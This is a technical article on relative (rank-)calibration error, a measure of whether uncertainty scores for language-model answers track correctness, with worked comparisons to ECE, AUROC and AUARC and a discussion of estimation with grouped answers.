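# Relative Calibration Error: Measuring Whether Uncertainty Tracks Correctness in Generated Text

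## Uncertainty scores, correctness labels and the ways of comparing them

Relative calibration error (RCE) measures how well an uncertainty score sorts a language model's answers by expected correctness. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it produces wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Researchers have therefore built many methods that give each answer an uncertainty score, which is higher when the answer deserves less trust, so that users can discard doubtful answers or pass them to a person. RCE compares these scores with judgements of the answers by averaging the gap between each answer's rank by uncertainty and its rank by expected correctness. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure as rank-calibration error in *Uncertainty in Language Models*.

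Huang and colleagues give two answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, as an illustration. On a question from TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions with reference answers, the model was asked which singer had a hit with "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face". It answered "Roberta Flack", which matches the reference. By one uncertainty score, the negative log-likelihood, fewer than 5% of the model's answers were as certain as this one. By another, semantic entropy, it was more uncertain than most, at the 86th percentile. The model was also asked what NASA had announced finding on Mars. It answered "Possible signs of life", but the reference answer is flowing water. The negative log-likelihood put this wrong answer at the 93rd percentile of uncertainty. Semantic entropy put it at the 81st, which made it less uncertain than the correct answer about Roberta Flack. Two answers cannot show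 which score is better in general, because that requires many answers and a rule for comparing uncertainty scores with correctness labels.

The second column holds the correctness labels. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers test a score against something that does, usually whether the answer was correct. A label may mark the answer as right or wrong, or grade it, for example by its word overlap with a reference. Liang and colleagues add that papers often leave the criterion implicit and then compare results based on different criteria.

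### The scores

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) starts from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, and the score is minus the natural logarithm of that product:

NLL = −ln P(answer | question) = −Σ ln P(token | question, earlier tokens)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36 and a score of 1.02. Longer answers tend to get higher scores because every token adds to the total, so some researchers divide the score by the number of tokens. Perplexity, a common variant, is the exponential of that average.

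NLL also depends on wording. A model that splits its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10" looks unsure, although both strings give the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to remove this effect. The method samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same (each must entail the other), adds up the probability in each group, and computes the entropy of the totals. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god. Three sampled answers are "Olympia", a full sentence naming Olympia, and "Corinth". The first two share a meaning, so they form one group. If that group has probability 2/3 and Corinth has 1/3, the entropy is −(2/3 ln 2/3 + 1/3 ln 1/3) = 0.64.

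Both scores need the model's token probabilities, which many users of commercial models cannot see. Lin and colleagues designed three scores that need only the text of the sampled answers. A small classifier, trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. These similarities are the link weights in a graph whose nodes are the answers. An answer's degree is the sum of its similarities to all m answers, including itself.

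The degree score is 1 − (sum of all degrees)/m², which is the average distance between two answers. If the similarities in the Zeus example are all 0 or 1, the degrees are 2, 2 and 1, and the score is 1 − 5/9 = 0.44.

The eigenvalue score approximates the number of different meanings. It is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the graph's normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where W is the matrix of similarities and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. For the Zeus answers the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 1, so the score is 2, one for Olympia and one for Corinth. Fractional similarities give a fractional count. Lin and colleagues got slightly more than 2 from ten answers to a question about Pink Floyd, and almost 6 from ten answers about the death of the singer Kathleen Ferrier, which were more scattered.

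Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors of the same matrix. Those with the smallest eigenvalues give each answer its coordinates, so similar answers lie close together. The score is the square root of the sum of the answers' squared distances from their centre. With two eigenvectors, the Zeus answers score 1. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes all three graph scores among its estimators.

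For the last method, Huang and colleagues showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its certainty that the answer was correct from 0 to 100. Dividing the rating by 100 gives a confidence in the strict sense, a score between 0 and 1 meant as the probability of being correct. Subtracting that confidence from 1 gives an uncertainty score. The wording of the prompt strongly affects the rating.

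| Score | What it needs | Attached to | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | Token probabilities | The answer | 0 upwards, no limit |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers and their probabilities | The question | 0 upwards, no limit |
| Degree | Sampled answers | The question | 0 to 1 |
| Eigenvalue | Sampled answers | The question | 1 to the number of samples |
| Eccentricity | Sampled answers | The question | 0 to the square root of the number of eigenvectors |
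| Stated confidence | A further prompt | The answer | 0 to 1 |

Two of these ranges differ from those in Huang and colleagues' paper, which lists the eigenvalue score as unbounded and eccentricity as lying between 0 and 1. Under Lin and colleagues' formulas, each eigenvalue contributes at most 1, so the eigenvalue score cannot exceed the number of samples, and three answers with nothing in common can have an eccentricity of √2. Whichever ranges are used, the scores are on different scales. Huang and colleagues recorded semantic entropies above 100, and a user cannot tell from the values alone whether a semantic entropy of 3 is more or less worrying than a degree score of 0.4.

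The third column of the table matters because a score attached to the question is the same for every answer sampled for it, good or bad. Lin and colleagues also defined versions of degree and eccentricity for single answers, and these were generally better at predicting whether a particular answer was correct. They reserve the word "confidence" for such answer-specific scores, whatever their numerical range. But some works treat confidence and uncertainty as interchangeable, as Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*.

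### ECE, AUROC and AUARC

Before RCE, researchers mostly compared scores with labels in one of three ways. Suppose a model gives five answers with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first, second and fourth are right. Its base accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 3/5.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. For a confidence c, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as the expected value of |Pr(correct | c) − c|. A finite set of answers rarely has enough cases at any exact value of c, so the usual estimate sorts answers into groups of similar confidence:

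ECE = Σ over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

If the two most confident answers form one group and the other three form a second, the first group has mean confidence 0.85 and accuracy 1, and the second has mean confidence 0.6 and accuracy 1/3, so ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.22. The result depends on the choice of groups. One group of five gives 0.10, and five groups of one give 0.38. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) also notes this weakness. The problem is exaggerated with only five answers, but it remains in larger samples. ECE also requires a score that can be read as a probability, which rules out most rows of the table above.

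AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct answer has lower uncertainty than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. The example has three correct and two incorrect answers, which make six pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order (the incorrect answer at 0.7 ranks above the correct one at 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. The scores can have any numerical range, but each answer must be labelled either correct or incorrect.

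The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) measures what a user gains by withholding the most uncertain answers. In this example, accuracy is 3/5 with all the answers included, then 3/4, 2/3, 1 and 1 as the most uncertain remaining answer is removed each time. The average of these five values, 0.80, is a simple estimate of the area. The best possible order would give 0.87, and a random order gives the base accuracy, 0.60, on average. AUARC can also be used with graded labels, with average correctness in place of accuracy.

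Lin and colleagues report such figures for Meta's LLaMA on TriviaQA. Rejecting questions at random gave an AUARC of 61.2%, rejecting them by the degree score gave 85.3%, and rejecting them by the true labels gave 87.0%. Keeping only the less uncertain half of the questions raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. The 85.3% is hard to interpret without the 61.2% baseline, because a model that is nearly always right gets a high AUARC from any score.

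### Absolute and relative calibration

ECE tests whether an answer's confidence score matches its probability of being correct, while AUROC and AUARC test whether the scores rank answers correctly. Geng and colleagues call scores designed to match the probability "absolute" and scores designed to rank answers "relative". They require an absolute score to satisfy P(correct | confidence = q) = q, so that 70% of answers with confidence 0.7 are correct. A relative score only has to rank answers by their probability of being correct.

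Neither property implies the other. Dividing all five confidences in the example by ten leaves AUROC at 5/6 and AUARC at 0.80, because the ranking of the answers doesn't change, but ECE with the same two groups rises from 0.22 to 0.53. If all five answers are instead given a confidence of 0.6, ECE drops to zero, because 60% of them are correct, and AUROC drops to 0.5, because the score no longer separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes the same point about any constant confidence equal to base accuracy.

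Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration deserves more attention. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) rates ranking as less interpretable and less useful for deployment than calibrated confidence scores. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, favor ranking. Their score is perplexity, which is not on a probability scale, and they want to pick good answers out of a batch, which a constant score cannot do even if it is well calibrated. They also found that during training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct final answers, test accuracy rose steadily while AUROC, which measures ranking, fell.

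An experiment in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) is relevant to this dispute. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. The experimenters used half of their labelled data to fit a correction to the confidence scores. Nearly every method then reached a low ECE, including methods whose raw confidence had been higher for incorrect answers, but AUROC still separated good methods from bad. When labels are available, testing the order of the scores therefore seems more informative, because a simple rescaling can fix their values but not their order. A user who reads "90% confident" and has no labels cannot fit such a correction, and good ordering alone does not make the 90% accurate.

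Relative calibration has two versions. Geng and colleagues require answers with lower uncertainty to have a higher probability of being correct, whereas Wang and colleagues require every correct answer to have lower uncertainty than every incorrect one. Suppose half of a model's answers have low uncertainty and are correct 80% of the time, and the other half have high uncertainty and are correct 40% of the time. This satisfies the first version, but AUROC is only 0.71 because some low-uncertainty answers are wrong and some high-uncertainty answers are right. RCE follows the first version by comparing average correctness at each level of uncertainty, so it would be zero in this example.

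Wang and colleagues also compute AUROC separately for each question, using pairs of answers to that question, and then average over questions. A score assigned to the question as a whole, such as semantic entropy, would be the same for both answers in every pair, so these averages are not comparable with an AUROC computed across questions.

### The name

The published name for relative calibration error is rank-calibration error. Abbasli and colleagues use that name, as does the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), and *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) uses it without the hyphen. "Relative" refers to the relative ranks of uncertainty and correctness, which the measure compares. It can be confused with "relative calibration" in Wang and colleagues' paper, which uses that term for what AUROC measures and "absolute calibration" for what ECE measures.

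A different quantity is called "relative calibration error". Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, defines it as (RMV − RMSE)/RMV for models that predict numerical quantities, such as properties of materials. RMSE is the root mean squared error, and RMV is the square root of the average squared uncertainty. Relative calibration error is zero when the stated uncertainties are, overall, as large as the errors. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), which applies the same quantity to separate groups of predictions, notes that RMSE and RMV do not depend on which uncertainty belongs to which error. Shuffling the uncertainties among the predictions would therefore leave Pernot's overall figure unchanged, but it would destroy the ordering that rank-calibration error tests. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*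 (2020), the abbreviation RCE stands for a third quantity, "regression calibration error".

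## How relative calibration error is defined

Huang and colleagues, who published relative calibration error under the name rank-calibration error (RCE), build the measure on one condition: answers with higher uncertainty should be less correct on average. To state it exactly, they define the expected correctness of all answers that share an uncertainty level u:

reg(u) = E[A | U = u]

Here U is an answer's uncertainty score, A is its correctness score, and E is the average over random questions from a benchmark and random answers that the model generates for them. With right-or-wrong labels, reg(u) is the share of answers at uncertainty level u that are right. "Reg" is short for "regression function", the statistical name for the average of one quantity at each value of another.

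The condition holds if reg(u) falls whenever u rises. An answer among the 10% least uncertain then also belongs to the 10% with the highest expected correctness, and the same is true of every other percentage. RCE is the average departure from this match:

RCE = E | P(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U) |

U is the uncertainty of one random answer, and U′ is the uncertainty of a second answer drawn independently from the same distribution. P(U′ ≤ U) is the share of answers at most as uncertain as the first answer, which is its rank by uncertainty. P(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) is the share of answers whose expected correctness is at least as high as the first answer's, which is its rank by expected correctness. In both rankings, lower is better and 1 is the worst. The outer E averages the gap between the two ranks over all answers.

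Suppose a score takes four values, each for a quarter of the answers.

| Uncertainty | Expected correctness | Rank by uncertainty | Rank by expected correctness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The RCE is the average gap, 0.125. The uncertainty score is too optimistic at level 2, where the answers are worse than their uncertainty rank suggests, and too pessimistic at level 3. Both errors count equally because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap. The 10% of wrong answers at level 1 do not add to the error because RCE ranks the levels by their averages, not individual answers.

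For a confidence score C, where high values are good, the second inequality changes direction:

RCE = E | P(reg(C′) ≥ reg(C)) − P(C′ ≥ C) |

with reg(c) = E[A | C = c]. This gives the same result as converting the confidence to an uncertainty score, for example by taking 1 − C, and using the first formula.

Every quantity in these formulas depends on the questions as well as the score. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that, under ordinary calibration, a confidence score can be calibrated on a benchmark but badly miscalibrated on a single topic within it. RCE has the same limitation. For example, a benchmark might have four history questions for every law question, with half of the answers in each subject at low uncertainty and half at high uncertainty. Suppose accuracy in history is 90% at low uncertainty and 50% at high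 uncertainty, while in law it is 40% and 60%. Accuracy over the whole benchmark is then 80% at low uncertainty and 52% at high uncertainty, so RCE is zero. On the law questions alone, accuracy is higher at high uncertainty, and RCE is 0.5.

### Invariance to rescaling

RCE uses the uncertainty scores only to determine which of two answers is more uncertain and which answers share a level. Applying a strictly increasing function to every score, such as multiplying by ten, therefore doesn't change RCE. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per token, so the two always have the same RCE. Dividing the total negative log-likelihood by the number of tokens can change RCE, because the divisor varies between answers and can change their order.

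This property allows comparison between scores on different scales, such as semantic entropy and the degree score. It holds only for functions that map different levels to different values. Rounding merges levels and can change RCE considerably, as some of the limiting cases below show.

Rescaling graded correctness scores, however, can change RCE even if their order stays the same, because reg averages them. Suppose two uncertainty levels are equally common. At the lower level, every answer has a word overlap of 0.5 with its reference. At the higher level, half of the answers have an overlap of 0 and half have 0.9, for an average of 0.45. The order is right and RCE is zero. If a researcher squares all the overlaps, the averages become 0.25 and 0.405, and RCE rises to 0.5, although the ranking of answers by overlap is unchanged. The coefficient of monotone association, the extension of AUROC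 to graded correctness in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, would stay the same because it uses the ranks of the correctness scores.

### Zero RCE and calibrated confidence

For right-or-wrong labels, Huang and colleagues prove a theorem that links RCE to ordinary calibration:

- If an uncertainty score U has zero RCE, there is a strictly decreasing function g such that g(U) is a calibrated confidence, with an ECE of zero.
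- If a confidence score C is calibrated, every strictly decreasing function of C is an uncertainty score with zero RCE.

The function g in the first statement is reg itself, because zero RCE forces reg to be strictly decreasing. Suppose the score has finitely many levels. The lowest level contains a share p₁ of the answers, so its rank by uncertainty is p₁. Zero RCE requires its rank by expected correctness to be p₁ as well, so no other level can have equal or higher expected correctness. The second level has rank p₁ + p₂, and the two lowest levels already account for that share, so every remaining level must have lower expected correctness than both. The same argument applies to each higher level in turn.

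Since no two levels share the same expected correctness, replacing each u by reg(u) keeps the levels separate. The answers that receive the confidence 0.7 are then exactly the answers from one uncertainty level, and 70% of them are right. For example, if semantic entropies of 0.2, 1.5 and 7 go with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 30%, g turns them into confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. No other function would do, because a calibrated confidence has to equal the accuracy at its level. (Between the values that the score actually takes, g can be anything that keeps it decreasing.)

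The second statement is easier to prove. Applying a strictly decreasing function such as −ln C to the calibrated confidences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gives uncertainties of about 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20. The expected correctness at each level is still the original confidence, so one answer is at most as uncertain as another exactly when its expected correctness is at least as high, and the two ranks agree everywhere.

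The word "strictly" is essential because a function that maps every score to the model's base accuracy would make any uncertainty score calibrated, even a useless one. The theorem also proves only that a suitable function, reg, exists. Nobody knows reg in advance, so a user has to fit it to labelled answers. With graded labels, the argument for the first statement still works, but g outputs an expected correctness score instead of a probability of being right.

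The ordering condition is older than RCE. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of right answers a user accepts against the share of wrong answers accepted, as the user raises the limit on uncertainty. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that such a curve is concave exactly when the probability of the predicted event never falls as the score rises. Here the event is a right answer and the score is confidence. The curve in the four-level example above is not concave, because as the limit rises the user accepts answers with 50% accuracy before answers with 70% accuracy. Gneiting and Vogel consider the ordering condition necessary to justify drawing the curve at all, since accepting every answer below some limit only makes sense if the answers above it are no more likely to be right.

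An RCE of zero requires slightly more than a concave curve. A concave curve can have a straight stretch, where neighbouring levels have equal accuracy. RCE counts equal accuracy at different levels as an error, because the score then distinguishes between answers that are equally good on average.

### RCE and ECE can take any pair of positive values

The theorem applies only when one of the errors is exactly zero. When both are greater than zero, there is no general relation between them. Huang and colleagues show that for any α and β greater than 0 and at most 1/2, some confidence score has an RCE of α and an ECE of β.

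Their construction gives every confidence level the same accuracy, 1/2 + β. The confidences average 1/2 and never exceed the accuracy, so the ECE, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is β. Because all levels have the same expected correctness, every answer has a correctness rank of 1. The construction then distributes the answers over confidence levels so that the RCE is α.

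When α = 1/2, the confidences are spread evenly between 1/2 − β and 1/2 + β. The ranks by confidence are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their average distance from 1 is 1/2.

For a smaller α, the construction uses K separate confidence levels. One lies at exactly 1/2, and the others lie in pairs at equal distances above and below it, which keeps the average at 1/2. (K therefore has to be odd, a detail that the published proof leaves out.) The gap for an answer is the share of answers with lower confidence. Averaging these gaps counts each pair of different levels once:

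RCE = Σ over pairs of levels of pⱼpₖ = (1 − Σ pₖ²)/2

where pₖ is the share of answers at level k. The sum Σ pₖ² is the probability that two random answers have the same confidence. It has to equal 1 − 2α. The K − 1 outer levels each get a share p, the middle level gets the rest, and a suitable p exists whenever K is at least 1/(1 − 2α).

Suppose accuracy is 60% at every confidence level, and 20% of answers have confidence 0.4, 60% have 0.5 and 20% have 0.6. ECE is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.10. The gaps in rank at these three levels are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, in that order, so RCE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28.

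None of the scores in this construction help tell right answers from wrong ones, so they all have an AUROC of 0.5, however many ties there are. Their RCE can be anything from just above zero to 1/2, depending only on how many answers share a value. It is 0.25 for a score with two equally common values and 0.45 for one with ten. This makes RCE harder to interpret than AUROC.

The restriction to positive values matters only for ECE. By the theorem, an ECE of zero forces RCE to zero, but RCE can be zero when ECE is large. For example, if answers given confidences of 0.2 and 0.1 are right 90% and 50% of the time, RCE is zero, and ECE is 0.55 if the two levels are equally common. A tiny positive ECE does not guarantee a small RCE. If confidences are spread evenly from 0.499 to 0.501 and every answer has a 50.1% chance of being right, ECE is 0.001 and RCE is 0.5. Changing every confidence to 0.501,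 an average change of 0.001, would bring both errors to zero.

### Limiting cases

The same formula gives the RCE of some extreme scores. Unless otherwise noted, the score is continuous, meaning no two answers share a value. The AUROC figures are for right-or-wrong labels.

| Score | Accuracy as uncertainty rises | RCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well ordered | Falls steadily from 100% to 0% | 0 | 0.83 |
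| Barely ordered | Falls steadily from 50.1% to 49.9% | 0 | 0.501 |
| Constant | One level only | 0 | 0.50 |
| Perfect separation | 100% for the first half, then 0% | 0.25 | 1 |
| Unrelated to correctness | The same everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | Rises steadily from 0% to 100% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Flat, then reversed | 20% for the first two thirds, then rises to 80% | 0.67 | 0.31 |

*Unrelated and reversed scores.* If a continuous score is unrelated to correctness, every answer has a rank of 1 by expected correctness, and the ranks by uncertainty are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average gap is 1/2. If a score is perfectly reversed and no two levels share the same expected correctness, an answer with rank v by uncertainty has rank 1 − v by expected correctness. The gap is |1 − 2v|, which also averages 1/2. (With few levels the average can be a little lower, such as 4/9 for three equally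 common ones.) RCE therefore cannot distinguish an uninformative score from an informative one with the wrong sign, though AUROC can. This matters in practice because changing the sign brings a reversed score's RCE to zero but does not improve an unrelated score.

*Scores above 1/2.* The maximum for a continuous score is 2/3, which the last row of the table reaches. In that row, the two thirds of answers with the lowest uncertainty all have the lowest accuracy, so their rank by expected correctness is 1, while their ranks by uncertainty average 1/3. For the remaining third, the ranks average 5/6 by uncertainty and 1/6 by expected correctness. The average gap is therefore 2/3 in both parts.

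If all answers have the same uncertainty, whatever that uncertainty is, there is only one level, both ranks are 1 and RCE is zero. ECE shares this weakness only when the constant confidence equals the base accuracy.

Real scores can come close to this case. Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to state the probability that its answers were correct, and nearly all its ratings were at the extremes of the scale. On factual questions, these ratings had an AUROC of only 0.559. Suppose a model states 100% for 95% of its answers and 90% for the rest, and these ratings are unrelated to correctness. By the formula above, RCE is (1 − 0.95² − 0.05²)/2, or just under 0.05, which looks like a good result.

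*Perfect separation.* Conversely, a score that places every right answer below every wrong one can have a nonzero RCE. Suppose half of the answers are right. These all have an expected correctness of 1 and share a rank of 1/2 by expected correctness, but their ranks by uncertainty are spread from 0 to 1/2, so the average gap is 1/4. The wrong answers all have a rank of 1 by expected correctness and ranks from 1/2 to 1 by uncertainty, so their average gap is also 1/4. The RCE is therefore 0.25.

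A perfectly separating continuous score has an RCE of (a² + (1 − a)²)/2, where a is base accuracy. This is 0.25 when half of the answers are right and 0.41 when 90% are. The RCE is above zero because the score assigns different uncertainties to answers that are equally likely to be right. If it used just two values, one for right answers and one for wrong, its RCE would be zero. This seems to be a defect in the definition for right-or-wrong labels, since the extra distinctions don't harm a user who sets a threshold. It matters less for scores in the middle of the range, where accuracy usually changes at least slightly from one level to the next.

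### Order and distance

The barely ordered score in the table has a perfect RCE of zero because expected correctness always falls as uncertainty rises, even though it only falls from 0.501 to 0.499. Discarding the more uncertain half of the answers would raise accuracy from 50% to 50.05%. The well-ordered score also has an RCE of zero, but discarding the more uncertain half would raise accuracy from 50% to 75%.

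RCE measures only order, so it also does not reflect how far apart the accuracies of misordered levels are. In the four-level example at the start, accuracies of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 gave an RCE of 0.125. If the second level had an accuracy of 0.69, close to the third, RCE would still be 0.125. It would also be 0.125 with accuracies of 0.9, 0.21, 0.89 and 0.2, although a user who accepted the first two levels and rejected the third would then make a serious mistake.

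Statisticians call that distance resolution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the expected loss of a probability forecast into terms that include reliability, which is how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed frequencies, and resolution, which is how far those frequencies lie from the overall rate. Under squared error, resolution is the variance of reg(U). It is zero for the constant score, about 0.0000003 for the barely ordered one, 0.083 for the well-ordered one and 0.25 for perfect separation. Resolution ranks the scores in the order a user would want, but RCE does not. ECE measures a form of reliability, while RCE measures neither reliability nor resolution.

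A low RCE is therefore useful only alongside a measure that responds to distance. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* describes its own measures of association as only loosely related to what RCE captures, and prefers them partly because an uninformative score always gets 1/2. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses RCE to check whether uncertainty is consistently ordered against expected quality, and reports it with AUROC and the average quality of the answers left after rejecting the most uncertain ones. Those two figures would reveal both the constant score and the barely ordered one.

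## Estimating the error from held-out answers

Computing RCE requires estimating reg(u), the expected correctness at each uncertainty level, from held-out answers with correctness labels. If the score is continuous, each level contains a single answer, and one label is a poor estimate of an average. Huang and colleagues therefore pool answers of similar uncertainty into groups, as the usual estimate of ECE does, and compare the groups.

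### The procedure

1. Sort the n answers by uncertainty, from lowest to highest.
2. Cut the sorted list into B groups of equal size (or sizes that differ by one, if B does not divide n).
3. Compute the average uncertainty and the average correctness in each group.
4. Find each group's rank by uncertainty, which is the share of the other B − 1 groups whose average uncertainty is the same or lower.
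5. Find its rank by correctness, which is the share of the other groups whose average correctness is the same or higher.
6. Take the absolute difference between the two ranks and average it over all answers.

Suppose five groups have average correctness of 0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20, in order of rising uncertainty.

| Group | Average correctness | Rank by uncertainty | Rank by correctness | Gap |
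|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.50, so the estimated RCE is 0.50/5 = 0.10. All of this error comes from groups 2 and 3 being in the wrong order. With B groups, swapping two neighbouring groups in a perfect order adds 2/(B(B − 1)) to the estimate, which is 0.10 for five groups but only about 0.005 for 20. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of groups.

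The ranks run from 0 to 1 because the procedure never compares a group with itself. If these five groups were the only levels of the score, the definition would give an error of 0.08. Without ties, the estimate is larger than the error under the definition by a factor of B/(B − 1), where B is the number of groups. With 20 groups, the difference is about 5%.

*Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different formula. It compares each group with all B groups, including itself, but still divides by B − 1. Every group counts as at least as good as itself, so both ranks rise by 1/(B − 1) and the gap stays the same. The formula also compares group totals instead of averages. This makes no difference when the groups have equal sizes, but a group with one extra answer can have a larger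 total for that reason alone.

### The indication diagram

Huang and colleagues plot the two ranks in an "indication diagram". The horizontal axis gives each group's percentile of uncertainty, and a bar shows its percentile of correctness, where 100% is best. If the score orders the groups perfectly, the bars follow a straight line from the top left to the bottom right. Where a bar stops short of the line, the group's answers are worse than their uncertainty suggests, so the score is too optimistic, and where a bar rises above the line, the score is too pessimistic. The RCE is the total area between the bars and the line.

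In the five-group example, the bars have heights of 100%, 50%, 75%, 25% and 0%, and the line passes through 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. The second bar is 25 points too low and the third is 25 points too high. Unless groups tie, the total area of the shortfalls always equals the total area of the excesses, because a group can move up the order only if others move down. The diagram can therefore show where a score is too optimistic, but not that it is too optimistic overall.

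In the diagram of eccentricity for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the bars beyond the 75th percentile of uncertainty are well above the line. Many of the answers that eccentricity rates as most uncertain are fairly good. The diagram doesn't show how good they are because, like RCE, it reflects only the order of the answers.

### What noise does to the estimate

A continuous score that is unrelated to correctness has an RCE of 1/2, because all its levels have the same expected correctness. In a sample, however, the groups almost never have exactly the same average correctness. One group might average 0.61 and another 0.58 by chance, and the procedure still ranks the first above the second, so the correctness order is random.

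The expected estimate follows from counting. A group's position in the uncertainty order and its position in the correctness order are each equally likely to be any number from 1 to B. Of the B² combinations, 2(B − d) put the two positions a distance d apart, so the average distance is

Σ 2d(B − d)/B² = (B² − 1)/(3B), with d running from 1 to B − 1.

Dividing by B − 1 converts positions to ranks and gives an expected estimate of (B + 1)/(3B), which is 0.40 with five groups and 0.35 with 20. The sum of these distances is called Spearman's footrule. Its known variance implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 for 20 groups, so a useless score will usually get an estimate between 0.25 and 0.45 with that many groups.

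Adding more answers to each group does not correct this, because equally accurate groups still come out in random order. The estimate keeps scattering around 0.35 and never settles at 1/2. Using more groups doesn't help either, because the average estimate, (B + 1)/(3B), only falls towards 1/3.

For scores with a low RCE, noise instead raises the estimate. The barely ordered score in the previous section, whose accuracy falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, has a true RCE of zero. With its answers split into 20 groups, the accuracies of neighbouring groups differ by 0.0001. Each group would need about 50 million answers for the standard error of that difference to be as small as the difference itself. In any realistic sample, this score therefore also gets an estimate of about 0.35, which is arguably more sensible than zero because the score is nearly useless.

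With 20 groups, a completely reversed order gives an estimate of 0.53. The estimate can therefore distinguish a reversed score from an unrelated one, although RCE is 1/2 for both. But an estimate of 0.30 is only weak evidence that a score contains any information. Noise affects the estimate most when group accuracies are close together, as they are for a model that is nearly always right.

### How many groups

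Choosing B involves a tradeoff that also affects grouped estimates of ECE. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* explains that wider groups average away more noise but resolve less detail. Huang and colleagues used 20 groups. Each group therefore holds 566 answers on TriviaQA, which has 11,322 questions, and 180 on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google. On Meadow, where the model writes titles for research papers about COVID-19, each group holds only 50. With right-or-wrong labels and an accuracy near 50%, the average of 50 answers has a standard error of seven percentage points.

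For ECE, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) cites a proposal by Futami and Fujisawa to make the number of groups proportional to the cube root of the sample size. The cube root is 22 for TriviaQA, 15 for Natural Questions and 10 for Meadow, so 20 groups may be too many for Meadow. This is only a rough guide, because the proposal is for ECE and there seems to be no corresponding rule for RCE.

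If the groups are wide, the estimate can also miss a large error. Suppose that, as uncertainty rises, accuracy alternates rapidly between a high level that falls gradually from 95% to 85% and a low level that falls from 15% to 5%. The RCE is 0.25, because half of the answers are much better than their uncertainty suggests and half are much worse. But each group contains equal numbers of both, so the group averages fall smoothly from 55% to 45% and, with enough answers, the estimate is zero.

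No procedure can avoid this problem entirely. If the alternation is fine enough, a sample of right-or-wrong labels looks the same as one from a score whose accuracy declines steadily from 55% to 45%, and that score has an RCE of zero. Similarly, Chatterjee and Barber state that without an assumption such as smoothness, every estimator of ECE has a worst-case error that does not shrink as the sample grows. Real uncertainty scores probably don't alternate like this, so noise is likely to be the more common problem.

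### Tied scores

A constant score has an RCE of zero by definition, but its estimate depends on how the software handles ties. Under the published procedure, cutting the tied answers into equal groups gives every group the same average uncertainty and hence an uncertainty rank of 1. The groups' average correctness still varies by chance, so their correctness ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the average gap is 1/2. Other ways of handling the ties give other results:

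| Handling of a constant score with 20 groups | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Equal groups that share one uncertainty rank | 0.50 |
| Equal groups with different uncertainty ranks, in arbitrary order | 0.35 on average |
| One full group and 19 empty ones, for an uncertainty score | 1 |
| One full group and 19 empty ones, for a confidence score | 0 |

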